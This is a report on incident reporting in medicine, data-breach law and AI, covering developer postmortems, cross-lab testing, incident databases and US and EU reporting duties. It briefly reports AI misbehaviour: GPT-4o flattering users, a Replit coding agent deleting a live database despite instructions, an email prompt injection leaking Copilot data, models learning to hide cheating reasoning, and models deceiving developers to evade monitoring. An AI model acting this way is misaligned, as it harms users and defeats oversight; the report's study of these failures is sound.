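A nurse who picks up the wrong bottle and notices in time may be the only person who knows about the mistake. Hospitals therefore ask staff to report errors voluntarily, including those that harmed nobody. These minor cases are useful because they are much more common than serious ones, which makes patterns easier to find. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 medication errors in a year and five cause serious injury. Those five may have nothing in common, but among the 1,000 the hospital might find 40 in which someone confused the same two bottles.

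A reporting system can reveal a pattern of mistakes only if people report them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that voluntary reporting in US health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could properly compare. They attribute this to the lack of a common national framework, which left separate schemes to collect different information. Staff may also be too busy to fill in a form, or may fear blame.

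Asking more groups of people can uncover more incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which health-care workers' reports most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped to find them. A patient may know that a drug made them ill after going home, where no nurse could see it.

Since 2005 the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act has protected much of the paperwork hospitals produce when they analyse mistakes, to encourage them to do so. A hospital can send reports to a specialist patient safety organisation, and an injured patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain them or use them in court. Reporting an error does not make the patient's medical record secret. INPO's members, by contrast, have only an agreement to keep its documents out of lawsuits, and that agreement would not override a court order.

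Drug manufacturers face stricter rules. In the United States, they must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch system. The manufacturers' duty bars them from keeping a known danger to themselves, and the FDA can compare reports from across the country. But manufacturers often learn of a side effect only because a doctor or patient chose to report it, so the compulsory system still depends on voluntary reports.

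As in aviation, the number of reports does not show whether injuries have become rarer. Reports of a drug's side effects may rise simply because the drug has been in the news, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the illness. To measure injuries, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of patients' records each year by the same method, whether or not anyone had filed a report. Without such a comparison, the evidence for medical reporting is the particular hazards it has uncovered.

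### What happened after states required notice of data breaches

A company whose customers' data is stolen may prefer to keep quiet. Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty US states passed laws that require such companies to tell the people affected. Some states also require them to tell the state attorney general, who can investigate and sue. Because states adopted different rules at different times, researchers can compare them.

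*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses about twenty years of identity-theft reports collected by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A simple comparison of two states illustrates the idea. Between 2006 and 2007, identity-theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a breach notification law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had not. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 reports per 100,000 people.

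No single state makes a perfect comparison, so Kesari compared each state that adopted a given rule with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of states without the rule. Kesari chose the weights so that the average closely matched the adopting state's record before the rule. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after adoption. Kesari then averaged the results across the adopting states, also taking account of differences such as age, education and internet access.

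| Rule | Average change in identity-theft reports | Change per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Company must notify the people affected | −5.55% | −4.50 |
| Company must also notify the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.58% | −10.67 |
| Company must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% | −10.43 |
| Company must notify people by a fixed deadline | −9.32% | −7.88 |
| Victims can sue | −3.40% | −3.66 |
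| Company must disclose the theft of encrypted data if the thief also got the key | −11.46% | −15.65 |
| Company must disclose even breaches that it considers low-risk | +4.91% | +5.15 |

Many states had excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, even if the thief might also have taken the key. The rule on encrypted data closed this loophole, which may have led companies to protect their keys better. Telling an attorney general may have helped because companies feared an investigation, or because officials were better at warning the public. The study cannot separate these explanations.

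The increase in the last row is harder to explain. Notices about harmless breaches may have made people more alert and so more likely to report identity theft, though Kesari found little evidence for this. Companies that can avoid a notice by showing that a breach is low-risk may also have more reason to invest in security and investigate properly.

These estimates need caution because they count reports of identity theft, and many victims never report it. Attorneys general and consumer agencies in about half the states send reports directly to the database, which probably makes identity theft look more common there. Some states had few years of data before their laws began, and the method needs a close match over that period. Kesari's table of main results gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell from it whether chance could explain the smaller effects.

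The laws also affect people in other states. Which state's law applies depends on where the customer lives, as Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) explain in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*. A national retailer with customers in one state that has a disclosure law may improve its security everywhere. States without the law would then benefit too, and comparing them with states that have it would understate the law's effect.

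Greenwood and Vaaler, whose work Kesari discusses, found however that states' first notification laws reduced neither breaches nor identity theft. Sullivan and Maniff agreed with Kesari that notifying regulators and credit agencies reduced identity theft, but found that rules on encryption and deadlines increased it. The result for notifying regulators therefore has better support than the larger effect Kesari found for encryption, though a fall of about 10% would still leave most identity theft in place.

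### Choosing between confidence and compulsion

Learning from failures and holding companies accountable require different rules. The threat of a fine discourages reports of near misses. But if a company could keep a large theft of customers' data confidential, the customers would not know to protect themselves, and nobody could hold the company responsible. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both aims, and suggest that governments may need separate ones.

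Confidential reporting suits small failures, which are numerous and seldom discovered by outsiders. Peer inspection can help with problems that employees have stopped noticing, provided the inspectors have some way to make managers act. Holding a company responsible to the public for serious harm instead requires compulsory reports to someone who can investigate and punish, with a clear threshold so that trivial cases don't bury the important ones. Dixon and Frase recommend a combination of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting for AI for similar reasons.

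The two systems also need a link, like INPO's duty to make sure that violations reach the NRC. Otherwise a company could report a serious failure only to the confidential system to avoid disclosing it. The law might require a language-model developer to tell a regulator promptly whenever one of its agents breaks into another company's computers. The developer's engineers could confidentially report attempts that their safeguards stopped, as long as this did not excuse the company from disclosing a successful break-in.

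## How developers share lessons from training and deployment

Language-model developers share lessons voluntarily, since no body like INPO can make them tell one another what went wrong. They publish training records and accounts of failures, test one another's models, and use a confidential exchange run by their industry body.

Developers of large language models have many lessons to share from training and deployment. A training run can collapse after weeks of expensive computing, or a batch of bad data can spoil a model. A safeguard that passed every test may fail within days of release, and customers may discover behavior that no tester looked for. A developer that hears about another's failure in time may avoid repeating it.

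### Training records

In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a model it had built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Engineers took turns watching the training run and recorded each crash and what they tried next. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises about two months of work on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Several times the *loss*, which measures the model's prediction errors, rose sharply when it should have been falling. The team learned to return to an earlier saved copy and resume training with smaller adjustments to the weights. It also tried a simpler training algorithm, which soon stalled, and switched back. If Meta had published only the final recipe, another team might have wasted time trying the same algorithm.

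The logbook covers only the training run, not how the model behaved once people used it. Meta has also shared less since then. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, it still disclosed 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, but it released Llama 4 a year later without a comparable report.

The fullest records now come from groups that don't sell a leading model. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Its 2025 paper on OLMo 2 reported that documents containing long runs of repeated text were linked to sudden jumps during training, and that filtering them out helped. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, published *The Smol Training Playbook* the same year. Its team had trained a small model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before noticing that it was doing worse than an even smaller predecessor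 had at the same stage. The model was split across several chips, and a bug had given each chip's share the same random starting numbers, so the team restarted training from the beginning. Comparing the new model with an old one exposed the bug, and anyone training a model can do the same early and often. OPEN-1B, released in 2026, goes further by letting outsiders audit the whole training run.

These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and some problems appear only at large scale. The guides are also mostly about getting a model to train well, with much less on training that made a model deceptive or weakened its refusals. That information would matter more to an outside evaluator.

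### Accounts of a failure after release

After a public failure, a developer may explain what happened, as companies did after the 2026 Hugging Face break-in. Two accounts from 2025 describe more ordinary faults.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer account that followed and compared it to a good *postmortem*, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

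OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company combined several changes in one update, each of which had looked good alone. OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers in post-training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

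The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a release over behavioural problems, even when the other results are good.

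Other developers could learn from this that a trial with users is a poor test for sycophancy, because users may like sycophantic answers. But OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave the new signal or a measure of how much more sycophantic the model became, so other developers could not learn how much user feedback is too much. OpenAI also did not publish any estimate of how many people followed bad advice.

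Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a failure that summer that was harder to spot. Users began complaining in early August that Claude's answers had got worse, and the company eventually found three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model.

| Bug | Began | What happened | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
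| Corrupted output | 25 August | Unsuitable words became likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Three models affected; no share given |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Confirmed in one model, suspected in two more; no share given |

The third bug appeared after engineers removed an earlier patch. They had added the patch in December 2024 for a similar fault, and removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the fault's cause. The patch had been hiding a deeper error in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. Whether the error occurred depended on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

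Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. When a routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, complaints jumped, but the company did not connect the two at first. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

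Other companies that use Google's chips could check for the compiler fault. Outside evaluators who tested Claude in the last days of August can recheck their results, which may have come from a broken server. The account does not include a measure of how much worse the affected answers were.

Both companies published their accounts after customers had noticed something wrong, so these accounts are weak evidence that a developer would disclose a failure nobody outside the company had seen.

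### Companies testing each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models and relaxed some of its filters so that they would not interfere with the other's testing. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about as good as its best models at protecting secrets in their instructions, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to draw out invented facts, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts.

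According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any model, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse. This help included detailed instructions for making drugs.

Testing another company's models also exposed mistakes by OpenAI's automatic scorer. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for those mistakes. Anthropic's tests covered situations that OpenAI had given less priority, such as whistleblowing.

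The scores don't support a ranking. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which people had tricked its own models, and a Claude model might resist those tricks but fail against others. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. A rival has the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because the other company will test its models in turn. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had nearly agreed to further tests.

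### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share safety information in confidence. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or block a known attack.

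In the first year, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that developers seldom pass flaw reports to competitors, a problem the exchange partly addresses. But the Forum has not published a count of the exchanges or described any flaw that a member fixed because of one. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum will enforce it.

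The agreement deliberately concentrates on the most serious risks, so GPT-4o's flattery and Anthropic's misrouted requests would probably fall outside it. Neither SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

### An invented example of the incentives

In an invented example, one of five firms has suffered a failure that cost it $10 million, and each of the other four has a 40% chance of repeating it. If the first firm explains what happened, the others will avoid the failure. Disclosure would cost the first firm $3 million in staff time and embarrassment, but would save the others an expected $16 million (4 × 0.4 × $10 million). The group would be $13 million better off, but the first firm doesn't disclose because it would bear the cost and gain nothing.

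Now suppose the five firms don't yet know which of them will fail first, and all promise to disclose. If each is equally likely to be first, a firm has a one-in-five chance of paying 3 million and a four-in-five chance of saving 4 million. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 million, so all five should make the promise.

The result depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected gain from the agreement |
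|---|---|
| No change | 2.6 million per firm |
| The lesson only cuts the chance of a repeat from 40% to 30% | 0.2 million per firm |
| Lawsuits raise the cost of disclosure to 20 million | A loss of 0.8 million per firm |
| One firm has a 60% chance of being first | A loss of 0.2 million for that firm |

A firm that expects to fail first more than about 57% of the time does better by staying out, even though it is the firm the others most need to hear from. The leading developer may be in this position, because it is often the first to train a larger model or release a new kind of agent.

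The promise is harder to keep than to make because, once the failure has happened, the first firm knows it is the one paying to share the lesson. It can save 3 million by saying nothing. If the other firms would discover its silence half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 6 million to make sharing worthwhile. The firm gains even more from silence when a rival's failure brings it customers. If each failure were worth 1 million to the first firm, it would expect another 1.6 million from letting the others repeat its mistake.

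The example also includes only the firms' money. If lawsuits raise the first firm's cost of disclosure from 3 million to 20 million because it has to compensate injured users, the extra 17 million goes from the firm to the people it harmed. Disclosure may therefore still be worth requiring by law.

### Competition

Lessons from training are the hardest to share because they often help a competitor build a better product as well as a safer one. A company that explains how it fixed a failing training run may save a competitor several weeks. It can describe the fault without revealing its training method, as OpenAI did with its reward signals, but readers then learn less.

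Limits on use, like those in the Forum's agreement, address the same worry, but they are hard to enforce because an engineer can't forget an idea when moving from safety work to product work. Private exchange also spares a company bad publicity, and the participant in the discussion of the Forum thought that lawyers and press officers might approve it more readily than publication. But customers, academics and smaller developers don't learn what was shared.

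### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices, but company lawyers may not know what a court would allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains how this uncertainty delays warnings. An engineer who finds a weakness in several companies' models needs legal clearance before contacting a counterpart, and may be too busy to ask for it. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and getting their opinion on a particular plan often takes months.

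The best-documented example is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed large-scale distillation campaigns by Chinese companies, but each sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

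Cybersecurity companies once had a similar problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block the legitimate sharing of information about threats. Congress protected this sharing by law the next year, because the agencies' statement did not bind private plaintiffs.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would do the same for AI. Companies could exchange information about six listed risks, including foreign theft of models, help with making weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. If sued, a company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified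 the Justice Department, which would have to keep the notice from the public.

Supporters expect the bill to change companies' behaviour. In a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that companies free of legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". The Just Security article comes from people with a stake in the bill, since their organisation advised its sponsors.

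Most of the opposition concerns joint delays. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts asked about agreements to slow or coordinate releases opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

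Some people doubt that AI companies need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Within a week of Lehane's remarks, however, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

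The suit shows that private plaintiffs are a real risk, at least for agreements to slow down. It has less bearing on a company that warns a rival about a fault. A bill limited to sharing information would avoid the most serious objection, and Congress could consider joint delays separately. Neither version would do much to help companies share lessons like those from GPT-4o, because sycophancy is not on the list of risks. Antitrust law is also a weak reason for keeping quiet about such failures, since a company can publish its account without an agreement with a competitor.

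### Security and privacy

A detailed account of how a safeguard failed can help someone defeat it again. The Forum therefore plans to share some tools only with selected recipients. This keeps a working jailbreak from most attackers, but also from small developers whose models may have the same weakness. Publishing a general description of the fault, without the exact prompts, would reach more of these developers.

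Companies can sometimes compare evidence without revealing it. Just Security cites a suggestion that they exchange *hashed* prompts when looking for distillation. A hash is a code computed from a text, and identical texts produce identical codes. Two companies could therefore learn that they had both received the same prompt without showing each other its text. But changing one word changes the code, so a careful attacker could avoid a match.

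User privacy also limits what developers can share. The most useful evidence of a failure is often the conversation in which it happened, and Anthropic's engineers could not freely read such conversations even to fix their own bugs. Removing names and personal details takes work and may remove the part that triggered the failure.

### Records that a court could demand

Legal risk may also keep companies silent. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, argues that it makes the companies best placed to understand AI failures the most reluctant to write them down. A person who sues over an injury has to show that harm occurred. An honest internal account of how a chatbot hurt someone would help prove this, and legal discovery could force the company to hand it over.

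He points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases pending. OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. He thinks many companies instead keep "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

The two accounts from 2025 fit this pattern. OpenAI admitted to a wrong decision and acknowledged risks to mental health, and Anthropic published its error rates, but neither described an injured user. This suggests that a company finds it easier to publish a frank account of a fault than of the people it harmed. It doesn't prove that lawyers removed anything, since the companies may have known of no injured users.

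McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. If a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking medication, for example, the lawyers might ask the engineers to test for that advice without giving them a description of the patient. The model may improve, but the engineers lose details that could explain the failure, and other companies learn nothing. The injured person may also find it harder to prove what the company knew. The legal protection is uncertain too, since a court ordered Capital One to hand over its consultant's report.

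A law could instead protect the analysis and leave the underlying facts open, as US law does for hospitals that study their own mistakes. Developers could then discuss causes candidly with one another, and an injured user could still obtain the conversation and the record of which model produced it. But the user's lawyers could not obtain the company's own explanation of what went wrong, which may be the hardest evidence for an outsider to reconstruct. Companies would also be tempted to label ordinary business records as safety analysis.

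Keeping no records is also risky. A company accused of ignoring a danger may need records to show when it learned of the problem and how quickly it acted. McGregor argues that incident reports are the best evidence a company can offer that its products are getting safer.

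## Reporting AI incidents: databases, definitions and legal duties

Because fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording harm, the public record of AI incidents comes mostly from outsiders. Volunteers and researchers collect news stories about failures, and a few governments now require companies to report the most serious cases.

### Collections built from the news

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping to give AI a shared record of past failures like aviation's. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document through a web form. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event as one incident. An entry describes the event and names the alleged developer, the *deployer* (whoever put the system to use) and the people harmed. One entry concerns a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

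Richards, Benn and Zilka counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025 (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Some incidents had a single report and one had 58. Most contributors had submitted only one report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. The collection therefore depends on what journalists choose to cover and what a few contributors notice.

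AIAAIC, a repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, also relies on public sources and human editors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the more automated AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. Its software searches news sites, groups stories about the same event and labels them by harm, severity, location and who was affected. This saves editors' time, but the monitor can't find incidents that journalists haven't reported.

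As with reports in aviation and medicine, the number of entries in AI incident databases does not show how often failures happen. None of these databases records how many times the same systems worked properly.

### Why press reports rarely reveal causes

A journalist can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but can seldom find out whether the cause was the training data, the company's instructions to the model or a broken filter. The developer holds that information and usually has no duty to share it. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that engineers therefore can't learn from the AI Incident Database how to avoid the same mistake.

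Hardly any entries in the database are backed by a detailed official investigation. One exception is the case of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published detailed findings, as they do for other transport accidents, and a later study used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

The database's editors have tried to get more information from companies. Since early 2023, they have marked reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. By March 2025, only 5.8% of the incidents added in that period had such an acknowledgment. The editors had also planned to ask experts for informed guesses about technical causes, but had not published any.

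Richards and colleagues argue that the records are still useful evidence of who takes responsibility after a failure. They examined all 962 incidents and looked more closely at the 48 with responses. Companies that were easy to identify were no more likely to take responsibility for an incident. Large technology companies that had both built and run the system often gave little or no formal response. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, video or audio). When companies did respond, harmed organisations tended to get a more substantial response than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

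These findings are tentative because they rest on only 48 cases and press coverage is uneven. A company may also have compensated someone privately, which would appear in the database as no response. But the records can at least direct legislators or journalists to cases where a known company has never publicly explained what happened.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection meant to record how failures happened. It contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing databases, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced by merging duplicates. Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and an exact quotation that supports it. They set aside another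 52 leads that did not meet this standard.

Each record covers what the agent could do, how independently it acted, what set off the event and its consequences. Any fact the source doesn't establish is marked as unknown. The registry also separates real harm from a demonstration that harm is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. This case counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. That counts as a demonstration because nobody documented a harmed customer.

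Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm, but this figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in actual use or of failures without an attacker. It occurred in only five of the 285 records that came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, so adding more demonstrations would lower the overall percentage even if agents were no safer.

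The registry is more useful for checking whether tests cover the failures that occur. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to find. The tests covered three of the twelve points of exposure in the registry, which also has 92 failures that happened without an attacker. A developer that used only InjecAgent would learn nothing about how often its agent makes destructive mistakes when no one is attacking it.

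The registry still depends on public disclosures, and their information about agents' privileges, financial losses and whether safeguards had worked was too patchy to analyse. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, which makes the check weaker than an independent one.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups, all of which can contribute to a single incident. *System factors* come from how people built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a malicious web page or a tool that stopped working. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

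Suppose an agent that handles a company's email sends a customer's file to a stranger. A newspaper could report the leak, but an investigator would need internal records to determine the cause.

| Possible cause | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The stranger's email contained hidden instructions | The text the agent read and a log of its actions |
| A filter for hidden instructions failed | The filter's settings and its verdict on the email |
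| The agent had access to files it did not need | A list of its tools and permissions |
| The agent misunderstood an employee's request | The request and the agent's written reasoning |
| Training had rewarded the agent for obeying anyone | Training documents and access to the same version |

One record is sometimes enough to identify the cause of an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions.

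Using a model's written reasoning requires more caution. Such reasoning has revealed an agent's plan to cheat on a test, but research cited by Ezell and colleagues found that penalising models for such thoughts can teach them to hide the behaviour.

Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some of this information in the incident report and having companies keep the rest for investigators who request it. That would be difficult when several companies are involved, because none would have the full record. For example, one may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the email service. The logs may also contain private messages, and a company that quickly deletes the logs to protect its users could destroy the only evidence of what went wrong.

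### What counts as an incident

People need to know what counts as an incident before they can report one. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the main definitions disagree, especially about events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, definitions may differ on whether it is an incident when a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine but nobody takes it.

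| Definition | A pharmacist catches the error | The patient becomes seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident |
| AIAAIC | Arguably an incident, once public | Incident, once public |
| OECD | Hazard | Incident |
| EU AI Act | Not a "serious incident" | "Serious incident" |
| California and New York | Not a "critical safety incident" | Not a "critical safety incident" |

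The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, while the OECD puts events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate category. The American state laws concern catastrophes and loss of control over the most advanced models, so they exclude even the patient's illness. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

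It is also unclear how to count incidents. If the same model gives the same advice to 300 patients, that could be one incident or 300. An engineer would probably count one fault, while a health authority would want to know about every patient. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsettled question. Without an agreed way to count, totals from different collections may not be comparable even when their definitions agree.

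### The duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover developers of the most advanced models.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Start date |
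|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No | August 2026 in the original Act |
| EU, Article 55 | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | August 2025 |
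| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Only deception | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Only deception | January 2027 |

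The start date of Article 73 became uncertain in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk system rules that the article depends on. For companies that sign it, the Code of Practice adds deadlines to Article 55 that match those in Article 73, with an extra five-day limit for serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights.

In California, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. By the time anyone can show that, the thief may have had the model for months. But developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even before any harm occurs, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They do not have to report deception during a test designed to provoke it.

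New York originally planned to require reports tied to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. It adopted California's definition instead, so companies can apply one definition in both states, though the deadlines still differ.

The deadline for reporting an incident generally runs from when the company becomes aware of it, so it doesn't help if the company never notices. A study of cloud services for generative AI, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Those incidents affected how the services ran, and a company would find it much harder to detect harm to a patient who follows a chatbot's advice at home. A company with poor monitoring might therefore file fewer reports than a careful competitor and wrongly look safer to a regulator who compared the totals.

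The public will learn little from these reports directly, because California exempts them from requests under its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary could show whether companies are reporting at all, but it probably won't describe any failure in enough detail for another developer to avoid it.

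### Two bills in the US House

Two U.S. House bills introduced in June 2026 take almost opposite approaches to reporting. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9333, which Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced on 18 June, would create a voluntary scheme for reporting flaws. H.R. 9477, which Nathaniel Moran introduced a week later, would require developers of the most dangerous models to report incidents and certain capabilities to the Commerce Department.

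U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) is the version of the bill that went through committee. NIST would run the scheme in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency. It would bring together companies, academics and others to agree on definitions, ways to rank flaws by severity and norms for disclosing them. It would also set up a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. A flaw would not have to involve harm or bad intentions, so the chatbot's overdose advice could qualify.

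The bill treats incidents much more cautiously. NIST would convene people to consider whether voluntary tracking of incidents is useful and worth the cost, and would report to Congress within three years. The bill offers no protection from lawsuits and doesn't promise confidentiality. People who already publish flaws might use the database, but a company worried about its legal position would gain little from using it.

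McGregor welcomes the bill's attention to definitions and its decision to start with voluntary reporting. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already collect information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. They could add other kinds of harm once they have the expertise. This may be the quickest way to get a system running, but it would not cover patients harmed by bad advice until a later stage.

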